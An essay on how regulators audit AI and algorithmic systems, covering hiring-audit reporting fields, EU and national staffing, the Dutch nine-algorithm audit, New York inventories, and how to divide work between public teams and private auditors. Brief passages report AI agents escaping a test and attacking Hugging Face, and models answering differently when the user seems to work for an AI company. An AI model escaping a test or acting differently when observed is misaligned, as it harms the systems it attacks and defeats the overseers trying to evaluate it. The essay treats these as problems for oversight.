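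| Nobody can tell whether an employer is covered | For each hiring tool: its name, how much weight its output gets, and the reason if the employer considers it exempt | Employer |
| Pooled data hides one employer's results | Number of applicants from this employer, with their results shown separately | Auditor |
| Test data bears no relation to the tool | Source of the data, how the auditor made it, and whether the tool itself produced the scores | Auditor |
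| The median stands in for the real cut-off | Every cut-off the employer used, with its dates and the impact ratios at that point | Employer and auditor |
| Missing applicants could reverse the result | Number of people of unknown race or sex, and how many of them the tool selected | Auditor |
| Auditors compare with different groups | The comparison group, and the counts for every group, however small | Auditor |
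| Several reports repeat one analysis | An identifier for the underlying analysis | Auditor |
| Nobody can compare one year with the next | Tool version, job role, date of first use, period of the data, and a permanent link to earlier reports | Vendor, employer and auditor |
| Complaints disappear | Date, employer, the office that received the complaint, and the outcome | City |
| A weak review misses violations | A completed checklist for each report, with the reviewer's name and reasons | City |

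Most of the auditor's fields would take little extra work, because the auditor needs the same numbers to calculate the ratios. Results for one employer may be harder to provide, since an employer with 30 applicants has too few for a meaningful ratio, but it could still report its counts beside the pooled figures. The public version might have to omit some counts for very small groups to protect applicants' privacy, while the city would receive the full table.

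The first field is the most important and the one employers would most dislike. Employers would have to submit it to the city even when they conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, because otherwise the city wouldn't know who was claiming an exemption. Gerchick and colleagues propose a similar rule for covered tools, under which employers would have to register each tool, along with a compliant audit, before using it. Extending the register to exempt tools would let an official pick 50 exemptions at random and ask for the hiring records behind them. If an employer claimed that a score had only 40% of the weight but rejected everyone who scored below 70, the records would contradict the exemption.

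## What regulators can audit themselves and what they must delegate

An official who requests records on 50 randomly chosen exempt hiring tools needs colleagues who can interpret them. New York's consumer department had no such experts in 2025. Other public bodies are better equipped, but most lack something that a specialist audit needs and must decide which parts of the work to delegate.

### What an audit demands of a public body

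A small team can audit a bank's loan tool. Auditing one of the leading AI models takes skills and equipment that few governments have.

| Requirement | Loan tool at one bank | Leading general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | A statistician, and an engineer who can read the vendor's code | Specialists in machine learning, computer security and each danger they test for, such as biological weapons |
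| Computing power | A good laptop or a small server | Many specialised chips, or supervised use of the company's own |
| Secure data handling | Protection for applicants' financial records | Protection for a model that may be worth billions of dollars, and for weapons-related findings |
| Knowledge of the sector | How lenders set cut-offs and record defaults | How AI companies train, test and release models |
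| Legal power | Orders to both the bank and the vendor, since each holds part of the evidence | Orders to a company that may be based abroad, including for models it hasn't released |

A regulator with excellent engineers still learns little about a vendor that refuses to hand over its training file. The power to demand the file is also of little use if nobody on the regulator's staff can read it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko (2026), *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team has to match the development team role for role. If a company employs someone to filter training data, the audit team needs its own specialist to audit the filtering properly.

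### Europe's powers and its staff

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers of the European Commission's AI Office over general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order a company to make changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Stan reports that the Office can also block a model from the EU market.

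The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late September the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That may be enough for a few serious investigations at a time, but not for regular audits of every large model sold in Europe. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to a Czech news item (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). AI Founders expects the Office to act mostly on complaints until it has more staff.

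The Office has at least made it easier to complain by opening one channel for the public, another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These channels could help a small office find cases it would otherwise miss, since an engineer inside a company may know about a fault years before any outside test reveals it.

More staff wouldn't solve every problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The agents had escaped from a test, and the act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Office could intervene.

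National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including the loan tool. Each EU country was supposed to name a single point of contact for market surveillance by August 2025. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. This is a crude measure of readiness, because a country with skilled staff could still be late with the paperwork. Still, a government that hasn't chosen a point of contact probably doesn't have an audit team ready. The delay of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives these countries more time.

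The Commission also has a specialist body for large online platforms, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. It opened in 2023 within the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Its staff inspect platforms' algorithms, run technical tests and advise on how regulators and researchers can get data securely. The Commission's enforcement officials can use the results in cases under the Digital Services Act. A small national regulator could hardly afford this scientific help alone. The centre's remit doesn't cover systems such as a bank's loan tool.

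### Britain and the United States

In Britain, existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, such as finance, broadcasting and data protection, and there is no single AI regulator. In 2024 the government set aside £10 million to improve their AI skills. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, that would pay for 100 specialists for one year across all the regulators.

Britain's data protection regulator can do useful audits itself and has the power to compel them. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools and had agreed to take part. It made almost 300 recommendations, some of them about tools that guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. The AI Security Institute has much deeper technical skills, but the government set it up without legal powers to demand access.

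The United States has a similar split. Federal bank examiners can demand records and know the industry, so they are well placed to examine a loan tool if they have technical help. The government's AI safety centre tests models by agreement with the companies. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reports that the centre had no head in November 2026, while the White House was drawing it closer. A body in that position may struggle to recruit, and companies may wonder whether politics will influence its findings.

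The new laws in Illinois and California rely mainly on private auditors. The best-documented public audits come from New York, where the state comptroller can examine government agencies but has no general power over AI companies.

### Why public bodies lack specialists

Uuk's summary of the Times article attributes slow enforcement of the AI Act to staffing and budget limits. Several causes are easy to identify, but nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes.

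Someone who can audit a leading AI model can usually get a job building one. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, though agencies can exceed it for some posts. Leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times as much. The pay gap is smaller for people who audit loan or hiring tools, because a good statistician can do that work without having trained giant models.

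Hiring rules make this worse. EU institutions normally recruit only citizens of member states, which excludes many experienced American, British and Chinese researchers. They also employ many specialists on temporary contracts. Work with classified material may require a security clearance that takes months, and a candidate with another offer may not wait that long.

Regulators may also lack the money to use a power, because a government may fund it years after granting it, as with Local Law 144, or not at all.

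Governments spread responsibility across many bodies. In an EU country, a financial supervisor may check whether a loan tool complies with the AI Act, while a data protection authority handles the use of applicants' records and an equality body handles discrimination. Each needs some technical knowledge but may not have enough AI cases to keep a full-time specialist busy. If ten regulators each hire one specialist, those specialists can't check one another's work, whereas in one office they could form two or three audit teams.

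Inside the Commission, too, different officials enforce the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and ChatGPT is now subject to both. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose proposal Uuk describes, wants the two groups to link their risk assessments so that documents from one investigation can inform the other.

### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

Despite these problems, a public body can audit algorithms competently. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines government spending and performance, published a general framework for the task in January 2021 and used it on nine systems over the next sixteen months. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) summarises the results, and *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) is the full report in Dutch.

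The auditors chose systems that were in use, affected many people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. These systems included simple decision rules, image recognition, and machine learning. The framework has 8 questions on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy, and more on IT controls. All four parts include ethical questions.

The agency had to explain how it limited each risk in the framework and supply supporting documents. At least two auditors scored each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk, unless something else about the system reduced it. The agency could respond and send more evidence, after which the auditors scored the safeguards again. The whole team then compared scores across the nine systems for consistency. A system failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

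| Purpose of the algorithm | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether people are medically fit to drive | Decision rules | Passed |
| Match traffic fines to vehicle owners | Data matching | Passed |
| Flag welfare payments for councils to check | Data matching | Passed |
| Assess applications for rent benefit | Decision rules | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Assess applications for state pensions | Decision rules | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
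| Assess businesses' claims for Covid support | Risk model | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Check whether a migrant is already registered | Search tool | Failed on several points |
| Judge the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed on several points |
| Forecast where and when crime is likely | Machine learning | Failed on several points |

Many of the faults were ordinary. Six agencies couldn't tell whether only authorised employees could access or change the algorithm and its data. An auditor can find this fault without understanding neural networks. The rent-benefit rules belong to a system that calculates €15.8 billion of benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to a document sent to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. An unauthorised change to such a system could affect many people before anyone noticed.

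The passport-photo tool was more worrying. The agency responsible for it had outsourced the software without clear agreements about how it should work, and didn't know which features of a photograph the software used. The agency couldn't check whether the tool still worked, or whether it rejected some groups' photographs more often than others'. The auditors learned this by asking questions and reading contracts.

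The auditors didn't establish whether the tool was biased. That would have required testing it on photographs of different groups, as Gender Shades did. Most of the nine agencies had not checked for bias, and the Algemene Rekenkamer concluded only that it couldn't rule bias out. An audit of safeguards is cheaper than a full technical test and can cover more systems, but passing one, like holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, doesn't mean that anyone has measured the tool's errors.

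The auditors had little trouble with technical secrecy. They could see the models they asked for, and the agencies could explain the main workings. This was partly because most of the systems were simple, and partly because the auditors were dealing with government bodies rather than private vendors, who might have resisted.

The results can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms, because the auditors deliberately chose risky ones. When members of parliament asked what share of all government algorithms would fail, the Court told the Tweede Kamer that it couldn't estimate this because no central list existed. The Court later surveyed government bodies and found 70 that used AI systems (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

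After the audit, the minister in charge of digitisation asked the ministries' own technology and privacy officers whether the six systems that failed could safely stay in use while the agencies fixed them. The officers said yes. Some agencies disputed the findings, and the auditors called the replies from the police and the migration service worrying. The Court can embarrass a minister in front of parliament, but it can't fine an agency or switch off its software.

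Other audit offices can reuse the method. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in the journal of the international association of national audit offices, presents it as practical help for auditors with few guidelines. The US Government Accountability Office published its own framework in 2021, which includes questions on governance, data, performance and monitoring. A small country's audit office could use a shared set of questions to begin with interviews and records, and bring in specialists only where the answers are poor.

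### New York City's list of its own tools

New York City also has the Dutch problem of the missing list. In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of how a sample of city agencies, including the police and the education department, governed their use of AI. A follow-up on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of the audit's three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city still hadn't set requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

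New York City relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes DiNapoli as saying the city still has no complete inventory. Agencies also disagree about what counts as AI, so if two departments bought the same software, only one might report it.

The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The increase could mean that agencies were reporting more honestly or just that they had bought more software. To find out, the city needs a separate list, such as purchasing records.

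Suppose agencies report 150 AI tools, and an auditor finds 100 AI tools in the purchasing records. If 60 of those 100 are also on the agencies' list, agencies seem to report about 60% of the tools they use, so the true total would be around 150/0.6, or 250, with about 100 of them unreported. This estimate assumes that agencies are equally likely to report tools whether or not they appear in the purchasing records. If agencies are less likely to report free tools or ones their staff built, which leave no purchasing record, the true total is higher. This check would need only a few people and no access to any model.

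The law required the city to create an office by June 2026 to assess agencies' algorithms and take complaints from the public. By late summer City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work. Six people could maintain a good inventory and examine a few tools closely, but they couldn't audit every listed tool every year.

An ordinary audit office can find faults in a chatbot. The New York City Comptroller (2025) audited the city's MyCity website and found that its chatbot gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers. To test such a system, an auditor mainly needs to know the correct answers, so a city official who understands housing or business rules may do this better than a machine-learning specialist.

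After a 2025 audit of state agencies, Comptroller DiNapoli planned a bill to require independent audits of the agencies' AI systems, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025).

### Twenty specialists and 2,000 systems

Suppose a well-staffed regulator employs 20 specialists in five teams of four, each team works 48 weeks a year, and a full audit takes six weeks. Each team completes eight audits a year, so the regulator completes 40. If it is responsible for 2,000 systems, auditing each one once would take 50 years, and nearly all of them would have changed or disappeared by then.

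Now suppose private auditors examine all 2,000 systems every year, and the regulator's teams spend a week re-checking each audit in a random sample.

| How the regulator uses its five teams | Completed in a year | Time to reach 2,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Full audits only | 40 audits | 50 years |
| Re-checks only | 240 re-checks | a little over 8 years |
| Two teams on full audits, three on re-checks | 16 audits and 144 re-checks | 12.5 years |

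All of these figures are assumptions, and a real audit could take much more or less than six weeks. The example is meant to show how the numbers relate to one another.

With 240 random re-checks a year, each audit has a 12% chance of being re-checked. Over five years, the auditor of a given system has about a 47% chance of at least one re-check. The yearly rate is below the 20% in the Gujarat experiment, but an auditor with many clients would still expect the regulator to re-check its work quite often.

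Private auditors account for most of the cost. At eight audits per team each year, 2,000 annual audits require 250 teams, or 1,000 specialists. If each specialist costs $200,000 a year, the total is $200 million, compared with $4 million for the regulator's own staff. That is $100,000 per system. Delegation moves most of the cost to the companies but doesn't reduce the auditing work. Requiring an audit every three years would reduce the need to about 333 specialists, and the same 240 re-checks would cover 36% of each year's audits, but a system could then go three years between audits.

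The regulator can also shorten its list by auditing only the systems that could do the most harm. If 100 of the 2,000 systems could cause serious and irreversible harm, its teams could fully audit them all every two and a half years without outside help. But to pick the right 100, it has to know that all 2,000 exist and what they do.

### Five ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the public body does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
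|---|---|---|---|
| In-house unit | Carries out the whole audit | The people who find a fault can also act on it | It covers few systems, and the best staff may leave for industry |
| Shared public laboratory | Tests systems for several regulators | Small regulators get specialists and equipment they couldn't afford alone | Regulators compete for its time, and it may not know each sector well |
| Commissioned auditors | Chooses and instructs a private auditor for a particular case | It brings in rare skills only when needed | The auditor may hope for future work from the company under examination |
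| Accredited auditors with re-checks | Approves auditors and repeats a sample of their work | It can cover thousands of systems | The company usually still chooses and pays the auditor |
| Supervisory body | Sets standards for audit firms, inspects them and punishes bad work | It can spot a firm that does poor work for many clients | It needs an established profession to supervise |

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency resembles the shared laboratory, although it serves one enforcer. The EU's AI Office may commission outsiders in some cases, and Britain's financial regulators already do. They can order a bank to pay for a report by a "skilled person" and can choose that person themselves, which avoids much of the conflict of interest in ordinary audits.

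The best-known supervisory body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It registers the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. It inspects annually the firms with more than 100 such clients, and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing those companies.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for auditors of leading AI companies. The government would have the final say on its standards, and the nonprofit could take away a bad auditor's accreditation. They chose this form because it could adapt faster than a government department. They also suggest several grades of accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm with expertise in computer security couldn't present itself as an expert on biological risks.

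The best of these arrangements depends on the system. Accredited auditors with frequent re-checks are a sensible choice for credit and hiring tools. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, so a public laboratory could examine all of these models, commissioning experts in subjects its staff do not cover. A national audit office can examine the government's own algorithms, since it already has access to agencies and some independence from ministers. A full supervisory body makes more sense once there are enough audit firms for it to compare.

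### Can an inexpert regulator supervise auditors?

A regulator that can't carry out an audit may not recognise a bad one, as the New York consumer department's weak review of hiring audits showed. A regulator that delegates audits needs fewer specialists, but it still needs at least one team that can do a full audit alone. That team should do some audits every year to keep its skills and learn how long a good audit takes.

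A regulator can also test auditors without judging every report. Authorities that accredit medical laboratories send them samples with known contents and check their results. An AI regulator could similarly give audit firms a loan tool into which its staff had secretly built ten faults. If most firms find eight and one finds two, the regulator has good evidence that this firm's audits are weak. For language models, Anthropic's published set of 56 models with hidden behaviours could be a starting point, but the regulator would need to keep making new ones because auditors could learn to recognise models that anyone can download.

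Delegation also depends on having competent auditors to hire. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the state's law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. The criticism is fair for leading AI models, where audit firms have to compete with AI companies for the same few people. If the law suddenly required 2,000 audits this difficult, inexperienced firms would probably fill the gap, and companies would be certified without much scrutiny.

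The shortage should be easier to fix for loan and hiring tools. Many accountants, statisticians and software engineers could learn to trace decisions and calculate impact ratios within months. Governments could introduce requirements in stages, beginning with the most dangerous systems, to give the profession time to grow. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialist organisations form a consortium or subcontract parts of an audit when none has all the necessary skills.

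Some tasks have to stay with the state. A private auditor can ask a vendor for its training file, but only someone with legal authority can punish a refusal. Private firms also shouldn't decide whether to fine a company or ban its product, because the public can't vote them out and the company needs a court or tribunal to challenge the decision in. The state can still lend an auditor its authority. A regulator could, for example, order the vendor to give a named auditor the same access as its own staff, and treat obstruction of the auditor as obstruction of the regulator.

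Public employees are not automatically more independent than outside auditors. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor, told Krywko that placing outside auditors alongside a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A government examiner who spends five years inside one company could also come to see its staff as colleagues. Moving examiners between companies every year or two would help, but some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

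### What standard records save, and what they don't

Standard documentation makes all five arrangements cheaper. Suppose auditors spend two of the six weeks in a full audit finding records and working out what the columns mean. If every vendor and bank kept the minimum file described earlier, an audit would take four weeks, and the five teams could complete 60 a year instead of 40. They would still need 33 years to audit 2,000 systems, so regulators would still need to delegate.

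Good documentation speeds up re-checks of audits even more than the audits themselves. A re-checker who has the original data, the model version and the auditor's calculations might finish in a week. Without them, the re-checker has to redo much of the audit. If that takes three weeks, the regulator can do only 80 re-checks a year instead of 240, and its chance of catching a careless auditor falls by two thirds. Requiring auditors to keep their working papers in a standard form may therefore help a regulator as much as tripling its staff.

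A shared laboratory could use the same documentation file when working for a financial supervisor and an equality body, and a commissioned auditor could start testing in the first week. A supervisory body could compare audit firms' working papers across many audits and investigate why one firm never reports problems.

A standard form barely reduces the other demands of an audit. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. The form leaves fewer documents to read, but someone still has to ask the engineer why the team kept a filter that removed certain applicants. It also doesn't provide the computing power or rare expertise needed to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

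In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A regulator that tests a model from an obvious government account could also get different answers from those ordinary users get, so it needs ordinary-looking accounts as well as the company's documents.

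Documentation rules work badly for systems that the regulator has never heard of. An agency that leaves a tool off New York's inventory is unlikely to volunteer a complete file on it, so someone has to look for missing systems in contracts, payments and complaints. That search takes persistence more than technical skill, and a public body with a few investigators can begin it before hiring any machine-learning specialists.
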